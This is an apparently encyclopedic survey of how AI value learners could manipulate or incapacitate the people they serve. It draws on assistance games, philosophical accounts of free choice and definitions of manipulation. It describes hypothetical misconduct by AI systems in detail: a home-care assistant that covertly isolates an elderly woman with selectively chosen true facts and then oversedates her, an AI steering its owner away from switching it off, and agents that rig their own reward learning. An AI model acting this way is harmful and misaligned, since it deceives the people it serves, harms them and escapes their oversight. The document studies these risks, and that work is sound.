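# Manipulation and incapacitation of humans by agents that learn human values

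## Agents that learn what people want

A value learner is an artificial agent that infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, answers and ratings, and acts on that inference instead of a fixed goal written by its designers. A natural task for such an agent is to give people what they would freely choose. But an agent could score well on this task by changing what people want, controlling what they see, making them easier to predict, or leaving them less able to choose. Manipulation is influence that steers a choice by bypassing or corrupting a person's own judgement, though writers disagree about exactly where it begins. Incapacitation is the impairment of a person's ability to perceive, deliberate, choose, communicate or act, and it ranges from sedation or confinement to death.

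### Why designers would leave the goal open

Designers usually give an agent a goal through a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for the agent to maximize. For some tasks the rule is short. Stuart Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of backgammon, where every position scores zero until the game ends and the final position scores between −192 and +192. Outside games, a short rule tends to leave out something that matters. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt it has collected and cleaning it up again.

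Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues that a very capable system with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap people to experiment on, since nothing in the goal rules this out. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that designers train a program to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, and then have a machine bring about as many of them as possible. Soares replies that such a machine would mostly build huge numbers of cheap mechanical dolls that trigger the recogniser. If the designers then insist on real humans, the machine can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Drawing on Russell, Soares explains that when a goal mentions only some of the variables an agent can affect, the agent will often push the rest to extreme values, and these may include things that people care about.

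This argument depends on how hard the agent searches, since a weak optimiser may never find the dolls. Soares mentions systems that optimise less strongly as a promising line of research but leaves them aside. His alternative is to specify values indirectly. Nobody can write a rule by hand for recognising a cat in a video, but programmers can train a system to do it, and perhaps they can also train one to learn what people value.

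*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) had already defined value learners as agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function (a scoring of outcomes, much like a reward function), so long as someone gives them an idea of what counts as evidence about it. Designers of such agents no longer have to write down what people want, but they must still specify how a choice or a rating bears on it, and a mistake there will affect everything the agent learns.

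### Learning from behaviour and from ratings

One way an agent can learn what people want is by observing their behaviour. Planning derives actions from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell introduced in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000, reverses this by inferring the reward function from actions. A robot that watches its owner in the mornings can learn this way that she values coffee, but it must then decide how to act on that. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a naive use of the method would produce a robot that washes its own face and tries to drink coffee, when the goal is to have the owner's coffee ready while she washes her face.

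The inference also needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. The simplest is that people act effectively to get what they want, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) still describes the method as relying on this assumption. Looser versions allow for mistakes and assume that people are more likely to take an action the more it is worth to them. Even then, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, many different reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour. People also fall short of their aims in ways that are not random. Russell gives the example of chess, where one player usually loses without intending to.

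Agents can also learn from human ratings. People score or compare pieces of an agent's output, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the designers train the agent to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. In *Superintelligence 21*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an owner rates a machine by saying "friendly". A value learner uses the word to infer what the owner cares about, and may do things that it does not expect to earn the word if the values it has learned support them. An agent that simply maximises reward treats the word as the reward and will get the owner to say it whenever it can. Russell wants designers to build the first kind of machine, which would treat a number that a person enters as possibly noisy evidence about her preferences and never as the reward itself.

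### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a game for two players, a human and a robot. The reward function contains a quantity, θ, that stands for what the human cares about. The human observes θ, but the robot knows only how probable each value of θ is. At each step both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's θ. The robot's goal is therefore always to maximize this reward, and it gets better at doing so as it learns what she wants. The game was originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is the simplest of a wider family now called "assistance games". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this setup, with an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not.

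Here, the person "knows" the reward function only in the sense that she acts as if she had it, and she may not be able to write it out. Russell compares this to the way people know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" without being able to state the rule.

The game gives the human a reason to teach the robot, which she lacks when it only watches her. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips, and has no other information, will infer that she clearly prefers them. It will make 90, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been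 worth 50. She does better to make one of each, losing 0.02, so that the robot infers she has almost no preference. The behaviour that is best in isolation can therefore be a poor guide to what a person wants, and a person who understands the robot will behave differently in front of it.

In this standard form, θ does not change during play, so the human's wants are settled before the robot acts. Researchers have used the model mainly for analysis, as in the off-switch game, which models when a robot would let a person turn it off. Hadfield-Menell, then finishing his doctorate, told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that inference methods at the time could not track uncertainty about human goals well enough for truly advanced systems.

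Today's language models trained on human ratings are only partly value learners. Designers train a reward model to infer what people want from raters' choices between pairs of answers, then optimise the language model against that reward model. A chatbot may well pick up a user's wishes from the conversation, but the method does not make it keep an estimate of what that user wants, including its uncertainty, and treat serving her as its goal. Arguments about ideal value learners apply to these systems only to the extent that their training resembles the ideal.

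### Choices and free choices

Even an agent that could perfectly predict what a person will choose would have good reasons not to give her exactly that. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has respected his decision but has not helped him. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who desires the drug and also desires not to desire it. Sotala also describes an experiment in which children know that they will receive the treats from whichever tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats anyway, and get two. A model that inferred preferences directly from choices would infer that they like having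 fewer treats.

Trusting the system can also mislead an operator. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. Either way, it can report that the friend is safe. An operator who believes the report may prefer the second option, but would reject it immediately on learning the truth.

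*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also points out that observed choices give reliable information only about the options people meet in real life. It gives reason to doubt that preferences inferred from behaviour deserve any authority of their own, since satisfying them may be only a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. Aiming at what people would *freely* choose is meant to fix this by discounting choices that come from ignorance, compulsion or deceit. It still leaves the decision with the person, so designers need no theory of the good life.

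Some writers would not use preferences as the target at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and AI systems in general with standards that suit their social roles. Those standards would rule out some conduct that predicting people's choices does not. They would also require someone other than the person served to decide what a good assistant does.

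### One client, four targets

In an invented case, Ruth is 81, lives alone and is recovering from a broken hip. Her family has installed a home-care assistant that orders her food, dispenses her medicines, passes on calls and messages, and talks with her during the day. It has been told to give Ruth what she would freely choose. That instruction has at least four readings when applied to how she should get about by September.

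Ruth's *present preference* is what she wants before the agent acts. In March she wants to walk to the shops again without help, and she tells the assistant to keep nagging her about her exercises even if she complains. An assistant that serves this preference will still be nagging her in September. Her *counterfactual choice* is what she would have chosen if her family had never installed the assistant. She would have given up the exercises around June and settled for a weekly taxi to a friend's house, so an assistant that aims at this choice books the taxi. Her *idealised choice* is what she would choose if she had all the facts about her hip, no one pressing her, and time to think. She would use a walking frame, which she now refuses because the neighbours might see. Her *later choice* is whatever she will choose or approve in September, after living with the assistant all summer. If she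 then chooses to stay indoors and have everything delivered, the assistant's own conduct since March will be part of the reason.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize these readings in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, θ changes over time with the person's beliefs, moods and preferences, and the agent's actions can affect it. The designers therefore have to choose which θ to use to score each step.

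| Target | Objective in Carroll and colleagues | The θ that scores each step |
|---|---|---|
| Later choice | Final reward, or real-time reward | The person's θ at the end, or her θ at that moment |
| Present preference | Initial reward | Her θ at the start |
| Counterfactual choice | Natural shifts reward | The θ she would have had at that step with the agent inactive, weighted by probability |
| Idealised choice | Privileged reward | One θ that the designers single out as correct |

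The four can disagree even when the machine does nothing wrong. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and some time later asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single course of action is best under every θ the person could come to have, and they argue that the formal description alone may not show which θ should count. Russell favours present preference, since he has the robot maximise the human's original reward function. Carroll and colleagues read the standard training of language models as closer to later choice, because raters judge an answer after they have seen it.

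The best-known version of idealised choice is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for humankind as a whole. According to LessWrong Wiki, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those predictions converge. Soares warns that if the extrapolation uses a powerful search for arguments that would bring a person to a settled view, it may find some that persuade without being valid, even some that induce psychotic breakdowns. Asking the person to label each argument as valid or invalid is a weak safeguard, because an invalid argument may already have persuaded them by the time they label it.

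Ruth's situation in September could arise in more than one way. In the first, the assistant manipulates her. It tells her whenever the local news reports that someone has fallen. When she asks about her hip, it gives her the worst of the published figures, all of them accurate. It is warm and talkative on days she stays in and brisk on days she goes out. It passes on her friend's invitations in the evening, when she is tired and likely to say no. By August she has stopped mentioning the shops. In September her daughter asks whether she would like to get out more, and Ruth says sincerely that she is happier at home.

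In the second case, the assistant incapacitates Ruth with a sedative. Her prescription allows one dose at night and another if she is restless, and the assistant decides what counts as restless. It gives the second dose on most nights, and eventually in the afternoons too. Ruth sleeps until noon, has trouble following telephone calls and no longer asks about her exercises. When the assistant offers soup, she nods. By September she makes three or four small requests a day, and the assistant grants them all.

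## What makes a choice free and what counts as manipulation

Whether Ruth's assistant has given her what she would freely choose depends on what makes a choice free. The five conditions usually proposed are that the person has true beliefs about her options, her faculties work properly, she has more than one acceptable option, nobody is threatening her, and nobody else has designed the wants she acts on.

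The sedated Ruth clearly fails the test, because she can barely follow a telephone call. The manipulated Ruth nearly passes. Her mind is clear, she can still phone for a taxi, and nobody has threatened her. Every figure the assistant gave her was accurate, but together they led her to overestimate the risk. The main problem is how she came to want to stay indoors. The condition that rules this out is the hardest of the five to state properly, and some of the others have problems too.

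### Wants that shrink to fit

Isaiah Berlin, in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), described liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires. He withdrew this definition in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) because it had the absurd consequence that one could make a man free by conditioning him to lose the desires one had decided not to satisfy. Any rule based only on whether a person has options she finds acceptable has the same problem. Under such a rule, the sedated Ruth would count as free because she lacks nothing that she still wants.

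Berlin's solution was to count the options open to a person, whether or not she wants to take them. Walking to the shops then still counts as one of Ruth's options after she has stopped wanting to go. But someone has to decide which options matter and how much, and Berlin admitted that nobody can count possibilities of action as they would count apples.

In Berlin's example somebody does the conditioning, but Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with wants that shrink without anyone intending it. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is possible through a process that the person neither notices nor controls. The fox is clear-headed and unthreatened, and nobody designed his wants, but his distaste would still be a poor reason for keeping the grapes out of his reach.

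Elster thinks a person can deliberately train herself out of a hope she has judged futile and still be autonomous. As a rough check on whether adaptation produced a preference, he suggests seeing if it reverses when the option comes back. If it does, adaptation is the probable cause, and if it doesn't, the person may have learned something about what she likes. For Ruth, this would mean relaying her friend's invitations to her at breakfast for a month and seeing whether she goes. The check doesn't work where nobody can restore the option, and because habits harden, a preference that survives may still have begun as sour grapes.

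### An intervener who never acts

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes a man who has no alternative but still seems to make his own choice. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will intervene only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done anything else, but Frankfurt holds him fully responsible because Black played no part in what he did. Critics reply that Black needs an advance sign of what Jones will decide, and that a sufficiently reliable sign would mean the decision was already settled.

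Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but if Jones also chose freely, then a free choice does not require a real alternative. Suppose Ruth's assistant would sedate her on any day she was about to go out, but she happens never to want to. Its log shows no sedation, and each of her decisions is her own, because whether a choice is free depends on what produced it. Her family would still be right to remove the assistant, because her safety also depends on what it would have done, which a record of its actions will not show.

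On Frankfurt's account of freedom, which his example of the unwilling addict illustrates, whether a person acts freely depends on how her wants fit together when she acts. Roughly, she acts freely if she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) discusses the objection that manipulated people might satisfy views of this kind. If someone could install a whole set of wants at once, the victim would endorse every desire she acted on.

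This is why the condition about where wants come from is needed. Without qualification, though, too many choices would count as unfree under it. Parents deliberately bring up their children to care about honesty, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the children unfree as adults.

### Petrov's breakfast

Stuart Armstrong, in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, examines this condition through variations on a real decision. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received an early-warning satellite report that five nuclear missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. Passing the report on could easily have led to nuclear war, but he disobeyed orders and did not do so.

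Some of Armstrong's variations change only the observer's position, which can hardly affect Petrov's freedom: Petrov has not decided yet, or he has decided and the observer has not heard. In another variation, the observer knows that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. In the next, someone gave him the porridge in order to determine his decision, and in the last, a man with a gun prevents him from reporting.

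Petrov has the same beliefs, faculties and options in both porridge versions, and eats the same breakfast. The versions differ only in why somebody chose that breakfast. Armstrong calls the deliberate version manipulation and the gunman's version coercion. An AI butler that understands Petrov well cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing, because it knows what will follow from serving eggs, porridge or nothing. Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to keep the butler ignorant. He concludes that avoiding manipulation seems to require "a form of indifference", in which the AI knows how its actions affect people's decisions but gives that effect no weight when choosing what to do, though he leaves the exact definition open.

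Several readers of the post disagreed. One argued that an agent's knowledge does affect what it is responsible for. Someone who gives a child a real weapon that looks like a water pistol is responsible for the resulting deaths, even though the child pulls the trigger freely, and a butler that knows what the porridge will do is similarly responsible. Another reader thought that a well-designed AI ought to steer Petrov, since this would prevent a nuclear war. Armstrong agreed about that case, but replied that some people, himself included, still value a certain level of non-manipulation, and that he was trying to work out what this means.

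One reader suggested, more practically, that the butler tell Petrov what it knows about breakfasts so that he can allow for their effect or resist it. This restores some of his control, as long as he can follow the explanation. The reader conceded that a large gap in intelligence would limit how much the butler could explain.

### Informing, persuading, coercing and deceiving

Ruth's assistant could have influenced her in other ways. It could have informed her by giving her the full range of published figures on hips like hers. It could have tried to persuade her that the pavements were too dangerous in winter and let her argue back. It could have coerced her by refusing to order food unless she stayed in, or deceived her by saying her friend had cancelled.

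Most recent definitions distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how each influences the listener. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes rational persuasion as offering facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny. The paper describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening the listener's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

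Coercion does not impair that capacity. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) adopt a definition in which the coercer reduces the victim's acceptable choices to one, which the victim then rationally takes. They add that a search engine can have this power over people who rely on it, because it can hide results. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents influencing one another, defines coercion in terms of incentives, as one agent threatening and imposing costs on another's options.

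*Inter-Agent Influence* limits deception to feeding the target false inputs, and says this takes skills that persuasion does not, such as spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues define deception more broadly. They count even a true statement as deceptive if the speaker intends it to produce a belief that the speaker thinks is false. They treat deception as one kind of manipulation, since a manipulator need not create any false belief. By this standard, the assistant deceived Ruth if it picked the worst accurate figures to make her overestimate the danger. When it held back invitations until the evening, it manipulated her without necessarily making her believe anything untrue.

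The categories also overlap in practice. *Inter-Agent Influence* describes an agent that combines deception and coercion to create the illusion that its target has no way out. Some influence seems to be neither rational persuasion nor manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, from which a smoker may learn nothing new. Nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any, are also disputed. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because changing a default takes effort, and people disagree about whether this respects the judgement of those filling in the form.

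### Definitions of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues list four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. All four are hard to define precisely.

A system has an *incentive* to change a person if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what. The incentive exists if a path runs from the agent's actions, through the person's beliefs or wants, to the agent's reward. But an agent may never act on it because it lacks the data or ability. A system can also manipulate people without such an incentive, as a language model may do after learning from novels and web pages in which people manipulate each other.

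*Intent* is meant to identify systems that reliably act on an incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about minds, and they leave responsibility with the designers. One possible test is to change the circumstances and watch whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If Ruth became sleepy in the mornings and lively at night, and the assistant then started holding back invitations until breakfast, the change would be unlikely to be an accident. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent, but leaving it out of the definition also creates a problem, because a system trying actions at random might manipulate someone once, and the definition would treat that the same as a settled pattern.

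*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. On their view, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents and coerced if she does not. This seems to leave out some open manipulation. A relative who sulks whenever Ruth goes out may wear her down in full view, without threatening her or giving her a reason. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also report that the philosopher Robert Noggle finds three common ways of characterising manipulation: as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. The third leaves room for cases like Ruth's, since pressure can be open.

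A definition of covert influence must also specify what the person is unaware of. She may not know how a system was trained, how it makes decisions or even that it is running. Most users of most software don't know at least one of these things, so if any such gap were enough, nearly all software would count as covert.

Identifying *harm* requires a baseline to compare the outcome with. If the baseline is the person as she was before, every change counts as damage, including what she learns from the news. How she would have developed without the system is a more sensible baseline, but for a system that recommends articles or videos, "without" might mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. The choice is partly political, since one of these baselines may leave people more polarised than another. Some researchers avoid the issue by counting all intentional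 influence as manipulation. By that definition, a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster is manipulative, even though changing what they believe is what makes it useful.

Several definitions treat concealment as central to manipulation. Daniel Susser and colleagues, as quoted by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires an AI system to steer a user covertly towards an objective that is itself hidden. This last definition fits a chatbot that secretly sells a product, but it fits a value learner like Ruth's assistant poorly, because everyone in the family knows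 the assistant is trying to give her what she will choose, and only its methods are hidden.

An account based on reasoning handles her case better. Akbulut and colleagues use Noggle's idea that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state" and undermines a person's ability to deliberate and to authorise her own decisions. They distinguish the harm done by the process of manipulation from the harm done by its outcome. The process is always harmful because it subverts the person's deliberation, while the outcome is harmful only if it changes what she believes or does, to her detriment, so an attempt that fails is still manipulation. This account is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what a sound state of mind would have been, and it is not obvious, for example, that a tired person who refuses an invitation is reasoning badly.

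The law sets a higher bar. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it has the same harm requirement. Ruth's family might have a case under this clause, but they would have to show that growing weak and isolated significantly harmed her, even though she says she is content.

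"Purposefully" is an awkward word to apply to software. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was finalized, suggests interpreting the word in terms of incentives, intent and covertness, where intent means a systematic pattern rather than human-like planning. The paper treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

### Byrnes's argument about free will

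All these definitions rest on the assumption that manipulation is something definite that better wording or measurement could capture. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher at Astera, questions this assumption in his essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, published on 11 May 2026. He asks whether manipulation has what some alignment researchers call a "True Name", a definition sound enough to build into the motives of a very capable AI. He currently guesses that it has none, or none that would be useful for this purpose.

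Byrnes claims that when something keeps surprising us in a certain way, we treat the unpredictability as a property of the thing itself. If its movements are hard to predict but their result is easy to predict, we say that it *wants* the result. Someone reaching for a mug may move an arm in any number of ways, but will reliably drink the coffee. People apply the same pattern to themselves and come to believe in an uncaused self that does the wanting. Any explanation of what caused a want then feels like a loss of freedom, and the better the explanation predicts the want, the greater the loss feels. A person who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach is making her want lunch may feel slightly like a puppet.

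Byrnes says that, on this picture, people call an action manipulated when its causes trace back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the press is really Bob's doing. The label also depends on approval, since people tend to call an interaction "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

Every human want has a cause. Byrnes infers that the better an agent can model a person, the less sense it can make of the idea that her decisions are her own, because it sees that they all follow from her biology, her circumstances and the agent's own behaviour. He compares the agent to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who wouldn't think of letting the rocks express themselves. An AI that wanted both to avoid manipulating people and to bring about a particular outcome could then gradually shift their wants and norms towards that outcome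 while classing all of it as helpful advice. Byrnes thinks that people who become good at influencing others already do much the same. They buy books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which describe the skill as influence rather than manipulation.

He considers the reply that a confused idea can be harmless. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but this would not stop him from plotting lunar trajectories for NASA. He would do that work with physics, though, and ignore the impression. By analogy, a capable AI would plan with its accurate model of people and ignore the confused one, which contains the idea of manipulation.

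Some readers thought Byrnes's argument relied too heavily on free will. One described deception without mentioning free will, as a case where one party communicates falsehoods or partial truths, the other forms incorrect beliefs and acts on them, and the result serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answered that he used the intuition only to raise the possibility that no exact definition exists, and that his case rests mainly on the failure of the alternatives he reviews.

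The claim about prediction is the weakest step. In Armstrong's two porridge cases, a perfect predictor would foresee Petrov's decision either way, and could still tell whether the cook chose the porridge for its effect on him. That difference lies in how the cook chose, and does not require anything in Petrov to be uncaused. Better prediction therefore does not remove every distinction between manipulation and other influence. Byrnes accepts that a definition based on the influencer's aim fits the intuition well and "has a lot going for it", but objects to it on practical grounds.

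### The baselines Byrnes rejects

The practical objection is that an agent with no interest in what people conclude cannot teach them. Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI may be to discover and explain unfamiliar truths, especially about AI safety. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a better way to put the point. In doing so, the explainer is optimising the listener's beliefs, which are entangled with her wants. An AI that did not care whether anyone understood would produce incomprehensible or careless explanations.

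As a compromise, one commenter proposed that the AI try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for any particular conclusion. It would work hard to explain a danger, but if people understood the argument and still dismissed it, the AI would not press them further. This answers a good part of the objection, since people can understand an argument without accepting it, but it does not settle which evidence the AI should bring up. Ruth could understand every figure the assistant gave her and still be misled by the selection. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants his listeners to understand, so good teaching depends partly on being right.

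A related test is whether the result depends on what the person wanted to begin with. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that if an AI helps someone buy shoes, and she ends up with blue ones whatever she originally preferred, it has probably manipulated her. Another reader replied that a shop assistant who truthfully says there are only blue shoes in stock would fail this test. A good argument can fail it too, because it brings different people to the same conclusion. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect manipulation, but it isn't enough to confirm it.

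The other baseline compares what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms had suggested this as a stopgap in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). Since he knew of no formal way to separate advice from manipulation, he proposed penalising the AI for both. Byrnes objected that even plain, true information can change what a person wants, so the rule would penalise an AI for telling the truth.

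Harms replied in the comments that this was correct, and that he was worried about an AI that could warp his values by telling him a series of facts. But he meant the rule to protect only what a person wants for its own sake, not the plans she makes to get it. He gave the example of learning on the drive home that an accident had closed the road, and taking a detour without any change in his values. An AI could likewise tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there. But it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering, unless the stories were needed to offset some other pressure on him.

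Byrnes later amended his essay to say he might have overstated the objection. The distinction does allow most everyday information. It does not settle the harder cases, because the stories about pigs may be true, and a person might be glad, on reflection, to have heard them. Harms agreed that the stopgap is bad in this respect and asked only why Byrnes thought it was worse than Harms did. Byrnes's remaining complaint was about engineering. He works on brain-like AI and has ideas for giving such a system a few simple goals, but he does not know how to give it one as abstract as respecting the difference between ends and means.

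He makes the same complaint about using idealised choice as the baseline. Under that definition, counsel moves a person towards what she would conclude on ideal reflection, and manipulation moves her away from it. He thinks the idea is worth considering but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result.

### Whether the definition has to be exact

Jacob Cannell proposed in an essay that AI should empower people, roughly in the sense of increasing what their actions can bring about. Byrnes criticised him for passing too quickly over the fact that AI can alter human desires. Cannell replied that Byrnes had misread the passage, which was about the technical details of defining empowerment. He accepted that desires can be manipulated and called this a complication for any approach to alignment. He also conceded that an AI seeking to empower people might manipulate them, if that was the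 best way to increase their long-term potential. He thus treated manipulation as something to balance against other aims, whether or not it can be sharply defined, and noted that parents face a milder form of the same trade-off.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, instead calls a change of opinion *legitimate* if the person would defer beforehand to the opinion she expects to reach. A chess player who wants to win would copy a grandmaster's next move even if she did not understand it, and people ideally defer to their own future views in the same way. They make exceptions for views they would reach while drunk or after somebody had systematically deceived them. Many people refuse heroin, although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not regard that change in themselves as legitimate. Demski admits that this is convenient terminology rather than a deep account,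 and he expects the full answer to be as complex as human values. Byrnes thought the word was probably better than "non-manipulative" but still did not define the idea exactly.

A rough definition of manipulation is enough for some purposes. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by language models in conversation, uses working rules for 15 strategies. For example, a model creates false urgency if it deprives the user of time to check by saying she must act at once. Akbulut and colleagues applied their own definition in experiments with 10,101 people. They counted manipulative cues in the model's output and separately measured changes in participants' beliefs and behavior. The cues did not consistently predict those changes, so a definition can be clear enough to apply and still not be enough to predict how much harm to expect.

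In all these uses, people or separate tools apply the definition to an agent's behaviour after the fact. Byrnes wants a definition that the agent itself will follow while it searches for ways to get something else. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, the reader who had proposed the shoe test made this distinction too. He said he was offering his best current way of thinking about manipulation, not a definition that would survive unlimited effort to get around it.

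Readers of Byrnes's essay disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that people could simply tell an obedient AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases, which would work decently without a theory of manipulation. Another imagined an AI that also wanted a world full of pink ponies. It would look for ways of talking to its owner that led to ponies but never seemed manipulative to her, and it might steer her away from asking the question that would make her switch it off. The first reader answered that an AI that truly wanted to obey would have no reason to look for such ways. On that view, an inexact rule can work for an agent with no strong reason to find its gaps. If an agent as capable as Byrnes has in mind did have such a reason, it would probably find them, and it might learn to avoid making its owner feel manipulated.

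## Why a learner may change what people want

An agent has a reason to look for such gaps if it can do its job better by changing the people it serves. For a value learner that aims at a person's later choice, five premises together supply that reason:

1. How well the agent does depends on what the person comes to want after it starts acting.
2. Its actions can affect what she comes to want.
3. Some of the wants she could come to have are easier to satisfy than others.
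4. It chooses its actions for their results, including their effects on her wants.
5. Nothing else in its goal makes those effects costly enough to cancel the gain.

If all five hold, the agent's best plan includes steering her towards wants that it can easily satisfy. Yudkowsky argues more briefly in *User manipulation* that, unless its designers prevent it, an agent that takes instructions from users will forecast more success in futures where the users give it easier instructions.

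How well Ruth's assistant has done depends on her choices in September. Getting an 81-year-old with a mending hip to the shops is difficult and may fail, while delivering groceries to someone who would rather stay in will almost certainly succeed. The assistant therefore does better if Ruth has come to prefer staying in by September. An agent can have this incentive without being hostile or wrong about what anyone wants.

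### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out part of this argument mathematically. It studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it, so its actions can affect what it learns. In the main example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because the paper assumes banking is the easier career to do well in. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer determines which reward function the child has.

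Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say. Suppose they always agree, and are equally likely to favour either career. The answer then reveals a fact that the child cannot change, and it makes no difference which parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *uninfluenceable*. In general, each possible world μ must fix the probability of each reward function R, and the agent's history h (everything it has done and seen) may matter only as evidence about which world it is in:

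P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent can act to improve its estimate of μ, but nothing it does changes the probability of R in a given world.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues say that this is not really learning, and they call the process *riggable*. A process is riggable if the agent's choice of plan can change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise, it is unriggable.

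A riggable process can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker now yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. The child accepts a certain loss of 1 under either reward function in order to be judged by the one that gives the higher reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice when it acts optimally.

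They also mention a program that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The program is supposed to find something out from the user, but it has a reason to tell the user the password because it earns more reward that way.

Designers could avoid all this by making the target independent of anything that happens after the agent starts. But they would then have to settle many details rigorously in advance, such as what counts as asking and who counts as a parent in the career example. Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, since people usually want to be able to tell an assistant that it has misunderstood them. If a correction can change the agent's goal, the agent may gain by encouraging some corrections and discouraging others.

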